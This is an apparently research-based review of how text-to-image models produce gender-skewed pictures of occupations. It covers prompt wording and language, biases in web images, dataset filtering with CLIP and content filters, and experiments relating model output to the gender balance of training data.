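$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \left| P(x) - 0.5 \right|$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts and $P(x)$ is the share of one gender in the pictures for prompt $x$. This score can't show whether a model exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data, even though the paper's title uses the word "magnifies".

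The models showed substantial gender skew, but its size didn't clearly depend on how much a language uses grammatical gender. MultiFusion, for example, was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages mark the gender of job titles. In a small example with six seeds, AltDiffusion drew only female dentists from a Chinese prompt and only male dentists from an Arabic one.

This may not conflict with the strong effect of grammar that Saeed and colleagues found, because the score measures how far the images are from an even gender split, regardless of which gender is more common. A masculine form that adds men lowers the score for a job that the model usually draws as female and raises it for one that the model already draws as mostly male. A real effect of grammar could therefore largely cancel out in the average over 150 jobs.

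Indirect prompts reduced the skew on average but did not remove it. For AltDiffusion, the reduction was largest in French and not statistically significant in Chinese. For MultiFusion, the reduction was not significant in English or Spanish. Feminine prompts produced images of women almost every time, as intended.

The gender star gave slightly less skew than either the direct or the indirect German prompts, but it mainly adds women. It could change a male lawyer to a female one, but where the English prompt had produced a woman, the prompt with the star did too. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this happens because of how models split words into fragments. *Jurist* (lawyer) is a single fragment, while the version with the star is split into *Jurist*, the asterisk and the feminine ending *-in*. The asterisk is rare in training texts and probably has little effect, so the prompt is close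 to *Juristin*, a female lawyer.

Neutral wording also had drawbacks. Pictures from indirect prompts matched the job title less well according to CLIP, and the models needed more attempts to produce 100 visible faces. The lower match may partly reflect bias in CLIP. If CLIP associates "engineer" more with pictures of men, it could give an equally good picture of a woman engineer a lower score. This problem doesn't affect the number of attempts, which suggests that the models did follow the longer descriptions less reliably.

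Less gender skew can be a sign that a model handles the prompt's language poorly. In languages that a model did not officially support, the gender balance was much closer to even, but the pictures matched the prompts badly. A prompt can't trigger the stereotype of a nurse if the model can't interpret the word for "nurse".

### A search for skewed prompts

Researchers who write their own prompts will only find the effects they think to test. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, automated the task with a method they first released in December 2025. A language model, Mistral 7B, writes a prompt for a photo of a person, with instructions not to mention gender. It builds the prompt one word or word fragment at a time, and the search scores many possible continuations at each step. For a prompt $s$ and a target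 gender $a$, the score is

$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid s, \epsilon_i)\right)$$

The first term is high for prompts that are natural according to the language model, and the second is high for prompts that tend to produce the target gender. A small classifier estimates the second term from the image model's internal activity on $K$ different samples of noise $\epsilon_i$, usually ten, so the search doesn't have to finish any pictures. $\lambda$ sets the weight of gender relative to naturalness. At each step, the search keeps the ten best candidates out of 100 and extends them. The search takes about 2.4 minutes per prompt on a powerful graphics processor.

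The researchers produced 100 prompts for each target, used a language model to remove those that revealed gender, and generated ten pictures with each remaining prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mistral's prompts produced 69% men without the search and 91% with a search for men. A search for women raised the share of women from 27% to 66%. The search also raised the share of men from 59% to 76% in a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias.

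The most useful results come from a test that fixed the job and let the search add only the description after it.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Men, no search | Men, search for men | Women, no search | Women, search for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 62% | 77% | 34% | 70% |
| Doctor | 67% | 82% | 33% | 78% |
| Engineer | 73% | 84% | 21% | 68% |
| Librarian | 53% | 75% | 39% | 75% |
| Nurse | 40% | 61% | 52% | 87% |
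| Scientist | 69% | 83% | 29% | 64% |

The share of men among nurses is surprisingly high compared with other audits, perhaps because of the added descriptions or errors by the classifier that labelled the pictures. But the shifts for the other jobs are also large, and a few words often cause them. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A doctor described as having "compassionate eyes" and a "warm smile" was a woman in 85% of the pictures.

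Some of the prompts are less neutral than they should be. The filter removed about 17% of the prompts from the strongest searches on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it may have missed others. One example in the paper describes a doctor committed to "her" patient. Another describes an engineer in a red dress, which doesn't state the engineer's gender but would lead most readers to expect a woman.

The search was also less effective on newer models. With Flux, it produced at most 68% men, while instructing Mistral to use stereotypes without naming a gender produced 81%. The result was similar for Stable Diffusion 3.5. In these tests, Plitsis and colleagues judged each candidate from one noise sample instead of ten to save computing time, so the weaker results may reflect a cruder search rather than fairer models.

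### How much one wording can measure

An audit with a single prompt template measures the gender balance for that wording. More pictures make this one measurement more precise, but they don't reveal how the model responds to other wordings. Suppose the share of women varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation $s$, and an audit uses $m$ randomly chosen wordings with $n$ independent pictures each. The standard error of the average is then roughly

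$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mn}}$$

where $v$ is the average variance within a wording, at most 0.25. Take $s$ to be 15 percentage points, an invented value. With 1,000 pictures from one wording, the margin of error is about 30 points either way. With 100 pictures from each of ten wordings, it falls to about 10 points for the same number of pictures.

A figure such as "33% women among doctors" should therefore come with the exact prompt and its language, and ideally the spread over several wordings. Two models are comparable only if they received the same prompts. The 82% men and 78% women that the search found for doctors show how far descriptions can shift one model's output, but neither estimates what an ordinary user would get, which depends on how people phrase their requests.

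## Why pictures on the web misrepresent who does which job

About a quarter of American surgeons are women, but the share of women in pictures of surgeons can change at several steps before the pictures enter a training dataset. Someone has to photograph a surgeon and post the picture. The web page has to pair it with usable text, a crawler has to find the page, and the picture and its text have to pass the dataset builders' filters.

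Suppose pictures of women survive one of these steps at the rate $r_F$ and pictures of men at the rate $r_M$. If $w$ is the share of women before the step and $w'$ the share after it, then

$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{r_F}{r_M}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A ratio $r_F/r_M$ below 1 means that women drop out more often than men. The ratios of successive steps multiply, so several small losses can combine into a large one.

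### Who appears in pictures of a job

Some workers appear in many more pictures on the web than others. A surgeon who often gives interviews may appear in hundreds, and most surgeons in hardly any. A stock photo of a surgeon may show a model rather than a real surgeon. Researchers have studied these distortions mainly through image search, which reflects both what people post and how the search engine ranks it.

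For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson collected the top 100 Google images for a range of occupations in July 2013. Three paid online workers labelled each picture. The researchers dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to label, such as hairdressers, who usually appear with a client. For the remaining 45, they compared the share of women in the pictures with the share in American labour statistics.

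When women held half the positions in a job, they made up about 45% of its pictures, though the reported odds ratio of 0.77 works out closer to 43.5%, with a margin of error from 39% to 48%. The pictures also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, but the evidence for this was weaker, because a curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data only slightly better than one that did not (p = 0.06). Both effects reduced the share of women in pictures of jobs done mostly by men, but they roughly cancelled out in jobs done mostly by women. Later audits found a similar mix of a male default and job stereotypes in generated pictures.

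In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They took 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "carpenter" and general roles such as "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2020, they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each category, using new accounts so that browsing history could not affect the results. A team of 6,392 people labelled the faces, with three people labelling each one. The researchers placed each category on a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men).

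For 685 occupations, the pictures from search results could be compared with American workforce figures for 2019. On a scale from -1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average occupation scored 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures, which correspond to about 54% and 57.5% men. Women's average share was therefore 3.5 percentage points lower in the pictures. This gap is modest, but an average can hide larger gaps in individual occupations.

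The team also compared the pictures with text. They used a model trained on Google News articles to measure whether each category's name tended to occur near words such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man", which was possible for 2,986 categories. Pictures and text broadly agreed on which categories lean towards men or women (a correlation of 0.5), but the pictures leaned further in both directions. Men predominated in 62% of the categories in the pictures and 56% in the text. The average lean towards men was 0.14 in the pictures and 0.03 in the text.

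The size of this difference depends partly on how one puts words and faces on the same scale. Before the researchers stretched the text scores, the most female category, "chairwoman", scored only −0.42, whereas some categories had only female faces. The result held when they stretched the scores in other ways. The pictures came closer than the text to what people expect. When 2,500 people rated the categories, the pictures leaned 0.025 further towards men than the ratings did, and the text leaned 0.084 less.

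### How pictures and beliefs affect each other

In March 2022, Guilbeault and colleagues tested how searching for pictures affects people's beliefs. The 423 Americans who completed the experiment were each given 22 occupations from a list of 54. One group searched Google Images for each occupation and uploaded a picture. Another searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

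The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. The gap was much larger for some occupations. People who had read about the occupation "model" rated it −0.32, while those who had looked at pictures of models rated it −0.62. This is partly because a text can leave gender out. But even among participants whose text stated a gender, associations were weaker (0.35) than among those who had uploaded a picture of a man or a woman (0.41).

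Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words for men with science and words for women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, but not significantly stronger than the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. The ratings are more reliable, but participants gave them moments after choosing a picture. The ratings also measure whether people associate a job with one gender, not how many men and women they think do it.

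Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of women in various occupations, and the estimates were quite accurate. Two weeks later, the participants saw search results in which the researchers had altered the gender balance, and estimated again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the new estimates.

Beliefs about who does a job can in turn affect which pictures reach the web. When Kay and colleagues asked people to choose one of eight pictures to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation, they tended to choose a person of the gender more common in that job, even after the researchers controlled for how competent or professional the person looked. People who pick photographs for blogs and company websites probably choose in much the same way. Blogs and business sites were the two most common sources of the pictures that Guilbeault and colleagues collected.

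Search engines may strengthen this tendency. In a 2024 article from Stanford, Guilbeault explains that search algorithms adapt to what users click, upload and download, so clicking on pictures of female nurses brings up more of them. The experiments measured people's choices and beliefs separately and did not track this feedback loop in a search engine over time.

### The text beside the picture

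In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned pictures posted on the web into training data for the largest of LAION's datasets. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. A program searched the code of these pages for pictures with alt-text, a short text that appears when a picture cannot load and that screen readers read aloud to blind users. They used only this text as the caption, even when the page had a visible caption under the photograph.

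Pictures without alt-text drop out at this point. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of the pictures on home pages lacked alt-text. Of the pictures that had it, 10.9% had useless text such as "blank". Website owners also write alt-text to rank higher in search results, and such text may list keywords instead of describing the picture. Schuhmann and colleagues' examples include a photograph captioned "sun snow dog".

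The program then downloaded the pictures and discarded files under 5 kilobytes and texts under five characters. It would discard a hospital's portrait of a surgeon if the alt-text were only "Anna". If the alt-text were her full name, the portrait would pass this step, but a model would learn nothing from it about the word "surgeon". These rules do not mention gender, and the figures on missing alt-text do not separate pictures of men from pictures of women, so the direction of any gender effect is unknown.

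### What the CLIP filter keeps

By far the largest cut came next. Schuhmann and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to check whether each text matched its picture. CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers $u$ and the text into a list $v$, and the filter calculates the cosine similarity

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. The filter kept English pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28 and other pairs with at least 0.26. It removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pictures and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English text.

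CLIP's stereotypes can therefore affect which pictures stay. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which CLIP labelled men as "doctor" or "executive" more often than women. For example, with the text "our new doctor", a man's portrait might score 0.29 and stay, while a woman's scores 0.27 and is removed (both scores are invented).

Hong and colleagues measured the filter's overall effect on DataComp, a newer dataset also derived from Common Crawl. They applied CLIP to 12.8 million pairs and kept the best-matching 30%. Amazon's face-analysis software then labelled about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The share of women thus fell from about 41% to 38%, and $r_F/r_M$ was about 0.87. A second labelling method gave a smaller difference in the same direction.

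These figures cover all faces, so they don't show what happened to pictures of doctors or nurses in particular. They also don't prove that CLIP's stereotypes caused the difference. Pictures of men may come more often from websites with careful alt-text, so even an unbiased filter might keep more of them.

The filter also changed the kinds of picture that remained. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Stock agencies pose many of their pictures to illustrate an idea such as "nurse", so the filter may favour typical-looking workers. English texts passed 48% of the time overall, but those containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, perhaps because CLIP can easily detect women in pictures. A portrait labelled "woman surgeon" may therefore have a better chance of passing than the same portrait labelled "surgeon". This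 matters because captions tend to state gender mainly when it is unexpected.

The gender imbalance also varies with age. Below the age of 20, female faces were more numerous than male ones and passed the filter more often. Above 20, both patterns reversed. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) found a similar pattern in the finished dataset, with women overrepresented among people under 30 and men among older people. According to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, an analysis of 1.4 million online images also found that women were represented as younger than men across occupations. A shortage of older women could matter most for jobs that people reach late in their careers, such as surgeon or hospital director.

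Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled about a million image links from the cleaned version of LAION-5B that LAION released in 2024. Only 46% of the links still led to the original picture, so the sample may differ from what the first Stable Diffusion models learned from. The researchers found 79,902 faces. A program called FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of them as men, depending on the part of the dataset, while another program, DeepFace, labelled more than 70% as men. This gap adds to the suspicion that DeepFace mistakes many women for men, and FairFace's lower estimate is probably closer to the truth.

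In 2025, 25.9% of American surgeons were women. The average losses in Kay and colleagues' search results (a ratio of 0.77) and from the CLIP filter (0.87) would together lower that share to about 19% in the pictures. This estimate is rough because the two ratios come from different collections, and stereotypes would probably lower the figure for surgeons further. Still, five of the six generators in the hospital study drew no more than two women among 100 surgeons. Either pictures captioned "surgeon" are far more one-sided than these averages suggest, or the generators exaggerate the imbalance they learn from.

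### Filters for attractive pictures and for sexual content

Model developers often filter a dataset again before training. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion learned partly from LAION-Aesthetics, a set of pictures selected by a program that predicts how much people would like the look of a picture. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions of pictures that scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, with those of the whole selection. The captions of the high-scoring pictures mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men less often.

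This filter therefore has the opposite effect from CLIP, but it may do little to increase the share of pictures that show women at work. Taylor and colleagues did not count occupations, but the filter gave high scores to many pictures from artists' and photographers' websites, and in a separate test on paintings, portraits were among the highest-scoring genres. A high-scoring portrait captioned "woman in a red dress" adds a woman to the dataset but doesn't show her doing a job.

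Filters against sexual pictures can disproportionately remove pictures of women. LAION only tagged sexual pictures, about 3% of the total, and let users decide whether to exclude them. OpenAI removed them, along with violent ones, before it trained DALL-E 2. It set its filters to miss as little as possible, so they removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule. OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) that the filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent.

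OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the filters may have been more likely to mistake an innocent picture for a sexual one if it showed a woman. To see how filtering affected generated pictures, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced mostly men, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

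The loss of captions seems too small to explain that change. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" among uses of the two words would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. The filters may have removed a larger proportion of the pictures that go with "ceo", or the generator may have exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI gave no picture counts for this example, so the change could also be partly due to chance.

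OpenAI's correction made some of the remaining pictures count more during training. In the company's example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and counting each dog's training error twice restores the balance. Each picture with "woman" in its caption would have to count about 9% more than one with "man", since 0.94/0.86 is roughly 1.09.

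To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of each picture was

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gave an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the picture counted four times. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple so that it would give more weight to pictures resembling the ones the filter had removed. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would have given every remaining picture the same weight, because all of them had passed.

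With these weights, one of the two words appeared 1% less often than in the unfiltered data, and the other 1% more often. After further training with the weights, the filtered generator also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had examined. But the weights undo only the filter's effect. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women as chief executives, and the weights move the filtered model back toward that imbalance. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less strict for DALL-E 3, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women.

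### Whether larger datasets are less skewed

Collecting more pictures in the same way does not correct a skew. If 19% of the surgeons in a million pictures are women, the share should also be about 19% in a billion pictures collected from the same websites with the same filters. The larger dataset contains more women surgeons, which may help a model draw one when the prompt specifies a woman, but the words "a surgeon" are still paired mostly with pictures of men.

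Tests on CLIP models suggest that training on a larger dataset can even increase bias. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on either LAION-400M or the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. They tested the models on portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work by Birhane's group and by Al Sahili and colleagues. The models trained on the larger dataset showed more bias, including a stronger gender skew in Al Sahili's tests, and in Birhane's they labelled Black and Latino men as criminals more often.

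The datasets also differed in how strictly LAION filtered them. It required a CLIP similarity of 0.3 for LAION-400M and later lowered the requirement to 0.28 for English pairs, so the larger dataset includes pairs that the smaller one would have excluded. The tests also covered models that match pictures with text, and a generator trained on the same data might behave differently. Still, the tests give reason to doubt that making a dataset larger is enough to reduce bias. Adding other languages does not solve the problem either, since Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a larger majority of men in the multilingual part of LAION-5B than in the English part.

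### Generated pictures as training data

When people post generated pictures on the web, crawlers can collect them for later datasets. This hardly affected LAION-400M, whose pages date from 2014 to 2021, before image generators were widely available. Some developers now train on generated material deliberately. Taylor and colleagues note that the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lists "synthetic data" among its training material, without specifying how much there was or what it showed.

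None of these studies measured whether generated pictures in the training data reinforce the gender skew. Simple arithmetic shows when they would. Let $r$ be the share of women in real photographs of a job, $g$ the proportion of generated pictures in each new dataset, and $c$ the share of women a model draws divided by the share in its training data. If every new model learns from real photographs and its predecessor's pictures, the share of women in the training data approaches

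$$\frac{(1-g)\,r}{1-gc}$$

If $c=1$, the model copies the share in its data, which stays at $r$. With the invented values $r=15\%$, $g=0.5$ and $c=0.7$, the share falls to about 11.5% and stays there, because each dataset still contains real photographs. If the datasets contained only generated pictures, the share would fall towards zero. A developer who generated equal numbers of men and women for each job would instead bring the training data closer to an even split.

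## How closely the model follows its training data

The effect of generated pictures on later models depends on how closely each model follows its training data. In theory, a diffusion model should reproduce the gender balance of the training pictures paired with a word. Researchers have tested this by comparing a public dataset with the output of models trained on similar data, and by training models on pictures with a known gender balance. In most tests the output followed the data, though rarely exactly.

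### Why faithful sampling gives 80% men

One might expect a network trained to predict an average to draw the more common gender every time. A simplified example shows why it doesn't. Suppose that each picture of a surgeon is a single number, +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and that 80% of the training pictures show men. Adding noise of strength $\sigma$ turns the picture into some other number $x$. For anyone who sees only $x$, the odds that the original showed a man are

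$$4\,e^{2x/\sigma^2}$$

When the noise is very strong, the exponential term is close to 1, so the odds are about 4 to 1 and the best guess is 0.6, the average of all the training pictures. When the noise is weaker, the best guess depends more on $x$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$, the odds are about 0.07 to 1, so the best guess is close to −1 (a woman), even though men are more common in the data.

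To generate a surgeon, the model starts with a random number and moves it towards the current best guess as the noise level falls. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for real pictures. In the example, paths from different starting numbers never cross, so the numbers keep their order. If the guesses are exact, the numbers at each noise level also have the same distribution as training pictures with that much noise. The lowest 20% of starting numbers therefore end at −1 and the other 80% at +1.

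Real pictures consist of many numbers, so "order" no longer has a simple meaning, but exact guesses still reproduce the proportions in the data.

### What the text encoder adds

The text encoder brings associations from its own training. OpenAI trained CLIP, the encoder in the first Stable Diffusion models, on a different collection of web pictures.

Like *LightFair*, other studies have found gender associations in the encoded prompt. *MoESD* (2024) plotted the encoded prompts for eight jobs that Stable Diffusion mostly draws as men and eight that it mostly draws as women. The two groups were clearly separate in both versions of the model. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026) found that the encoder places "nurse" closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". *FAIRT2V* compared 16 neutral job prompts with versions that specified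 "male" or "female" and concluded that the encoded text is the main source of demographic bias in text-to-video models.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Male-dominated and female-dominated jobs also differ in other ways, such as tools and workplaces, so a plot might separate the two groups even if the encoder had learned nothing about gender. The distance between "nurse" and "female nurse" is more direct evidence, but it doesn't determine how many women the model draws. The encoder always turns the same prompt into the same numbers, and the denoising network learns from the training pictures what to draw for those numbers. With enough pictures captioned "a nurse", it could learn the proportion of women in them, however close the encoder had placed "nurse" to "female nurse".

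For this reason, the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also seems to overstate the encoder's effect when it claims that an encoder that ties "doctor" mainly to men restricts the picture before generation begins. The encoder's associations probably matter most for rare words and unusual prompts, because the denoising network then has to rely on what it learned from similar texts.

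The denoising network has its own associations too. Mansi and colleagues identified the weights in Stable Diffusion's denoising network that most affect how well a picture matches a given concept. They report that the overlaps between concepts show the same gender bias as in the text encoder, with "nurse" sharing more with "female nurse" than with "male nurse". Existing methods that edit only one of the two parts made the pictures less one-sided, but fewer of the pictures showed the job recognisably. This suggests that the two parts are closely adapted to each other. Because a change to either part can shift the gender balance, we can't tell from a successful edit where the skew came from.

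### Who appears in LAION-400M

To compare a model with its training data, researchers need to know who appears in the data. LAION's datasets contain no gender labels, and earlier studies labelled only samples or selected parts. In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues published labels for all 376 million image-text pairs in LAION-400M that were still online when they downloaded it in September 2022, about 91% of the original dataset.

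They started with YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each person it finds. It produced about 277 million boxes. A human reviewer checked 200 pictures and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for at least one person. The researchers then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

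To label gender, they first had three models that accept pictures and text sort three million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the full dataset. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back from training, but this figure probably overstates its accuracy because the three models had also agreed on most of those boxes. On two datasets labelled by other researchers, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

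Two people also labelled 648 of the pictures. They never chose "male" where the classifier had chosen "female", or the reverse. In most disagreements, the classifier had labelled a picture male or female and the people considered it unclear or mixed. The classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Such errors could exaggerate stereotypes in the data if, for example, it labelled a figure male because of a hard hat.

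About 42% of the boxes showed men, 35% showed women, and the classifier labelled the rest as mixed or unclear. Men made up about 55% of the people with a clear label. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found an even balance of men and women in a sample of 88,714 pictures from the larger LAION-5B, whereas Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had found a majority of men in their sample.

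Girrbach and colleagues suggest that CLIP models treat men as the default because men are the majority in the training data. But a majority of 55% seems too small to explain much on its own, and it can't explain generators that draw two women or fewer among 100 surgeons. Explaining those results requires looking at the training pictures paired with a particular word, such as "surgeon".

### From captions to generated pictures

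Girrbach and colleagues measured the skew for 3,710 words that describe people, most of them from the list of occupations and social roles that Guilbeault and colleagues had used to study image search. For each word, they found all the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

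Pictures of men and women together had to be excluded because a caption describes the whole picture. If a photograph shows a man and a woman and its caption mentions "a lawyer", the labels don't show which of them is the lawyer. About 17% of the pictures with people showed both men and women.

The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate pictures with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They aimed for 100 usable pictures per word from each model, or 742,000 in total. A picture was usable only if it showed exactly one person, whom a labelling model recognised as a man or a woman. The researchers made at most 500 attempts at each word.

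For both models, the correlation between the share of women in the dataset and the share in the generated pictures was 0.80. A correlation of 1 would mean that the words fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that a straight line doesn't help predict one share from the other. The square of the correlation, $R^2$, was about 0.64, so a straight line based on the dataset accounts for about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in the generated pictures.

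The remaining 36% of the variance still allows large errors for single words. The typical error is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ times the standard deviation between words. For example, if the share of women varied between words with a hypothetical standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a prediction from the dataset would typically miss by about 18 points. The dataset is therefore a good guide to which words lean towards women, but it doesn't reliably predict the share of women the model will draw for a particular job.

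The correlation also doesn't show that the two shares are equal. A model that doubled every word's distance from an even split would still have a correlation of 1 with its training data.

### The same comparison for CLIP

CLIP doesn't draw pictures, so Girrbach and colleagues measured its associations through similarity scores. They took a set of pictures of women, $F$, and a set of pictures of men, $M$, and calculated for each word $c$

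$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the encoded picture and the encoded word. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the words on a common scale.

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the correlation with the dataset was 0.84 ($R^2$ = 0.71) when the test pictures also came from LAION-400M, and 0.80 and 0.75 with two other sets of test pictures. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for a separate list of words that included many adjectives, which often appear in captions unrelated to people.

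The CLIP result is in one respect better evidence than the Stable Diffusion result, because these CLIP models learned from the dataset that the researchers had labelled. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from the English part of LAION-5B, according to *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to pair words with pictures in similar ways, but they couldn't check this without labelling the larger one. Any differences between the datasets would tend to lower the correlation, so the true correlation between Stable Diffusion and its own training data may be higher than 0.80.

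Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from measurement error. For example, a caption with the surname "Baker" counts towards the occupation "baker". Chance in the generated pictures accounts for little of it. With 100 pictures per word, the standard error is at most 5 points, which would contribute less than 3% of the variation between words if their spread were 30 points. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points.

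### Whether the data cause the skew

Even a very high correlation would not prove that the model learned its skew from these particular pictures. The same stereotypes appear across the web, so a generator trained on an entirely different collection would probably also resemble LAION-400M. In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, some of the resemblance may come from the text encoder, which learned from OpenAI's data.

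Comparing models trained on different datasets is a better test. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other factor studied, and the model's architecture made little difference. Models tended to be more biased when developers had used sophisticated methods to filter the training data for better performance. This fits the CLIP filter's tendency to favour pictures of men. But the study compared existing models, which may have differed in several ways at once.

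In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator only on CC12M, a public dataset of about 12 million captioned pictures, so they knew its training data exactly. They studied everyday objects instead of people. For each object, they compared how strongly the training pictures and the generated pictures favoured one attribute over others of the same type, such as ceramic over wooden for bowls. The correlation between the two was 0.85. However, the same program scored both sets of pictures, so its errors may have made them look more alike than they were.

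The generator doesn't always match its training data. Flying birds were fairly common in the training pictures, but it rarely drew one unless the prompt asked for it. This may be because captions for such pictures often include the word "flying", so the model doesn't learn to associate them with "bird" alone. The same could happen with pictures of women surgeons if the captions tend to mention that they are women.

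### Training on a known gender balance

The most direct test is to change the gender balance of the training pictures and see whether the output changes with it. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on collections of faces. These models take no prompt, so they can learn only the overall proportion of men and women.

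In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) used SDXL to generate about 89,000 pictures of people in 170 professions, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They then fine-tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures. They trained one version of each model with captions that stated the person's gender and ethnicity, and another with captions that left them out. To test the models, they generated ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity.

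| Experiment | Women in the training pictures | Women in the output before | Women in the output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perera and Patel, 70,000 faces | 55.3% | – | 58% |
| Perera and Patel, 28,760 faces | 48.6% | – | 46% |
| Esposito and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender in captions | about 50% | 31% | 47% |
| Esposito and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, no gender in captions | about 50% | 31% | 61% |
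| Esposito and colleagues, SDXL, gender in captions | about 50% | 32% | 31% |
| Esposito and colleagues, SDXL, no gender in captions | about 50% | 32% | 38% |

The face models stayed within three points of their training data. The remaining difference is unlikely to come from chance variation in the generated pictures, because Perera and Patel generated as many pictures as they had used for training.

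They also trained models on smaller sets that were exactly half men and half women. Models trained on 300 or 10,000 faces from the larger collection produced mostly women, the model trained on 1,000 produced more men, and those trained on 700 or 5,000 stayed closer to balance. The results followed no steady pattern, which suggests that individual training runs can drift in either direction. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) likewise found that a diffusion model trained on a balanced set of faces drew more men than women.

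Captions made a large difference in the fine-tuning experiment. In both models, the share of women rose more when captions left out gender than when they stated it. This is expected, because a picture captioned "doctor" trains the model directly on the word in the test prompt, while one captioned "female doctor" trains it on that phrase and only indirectly on "doctor".

Fine-tuning on the new pictures raised the share in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 61%, well above the 50% in those pictures. The share in SDXL hardly changed. Esposito and colleagues don't know why the two models responded differently. Fine-tuning builds on what a model has already learned, so the output need not match the balance of the new pictures.

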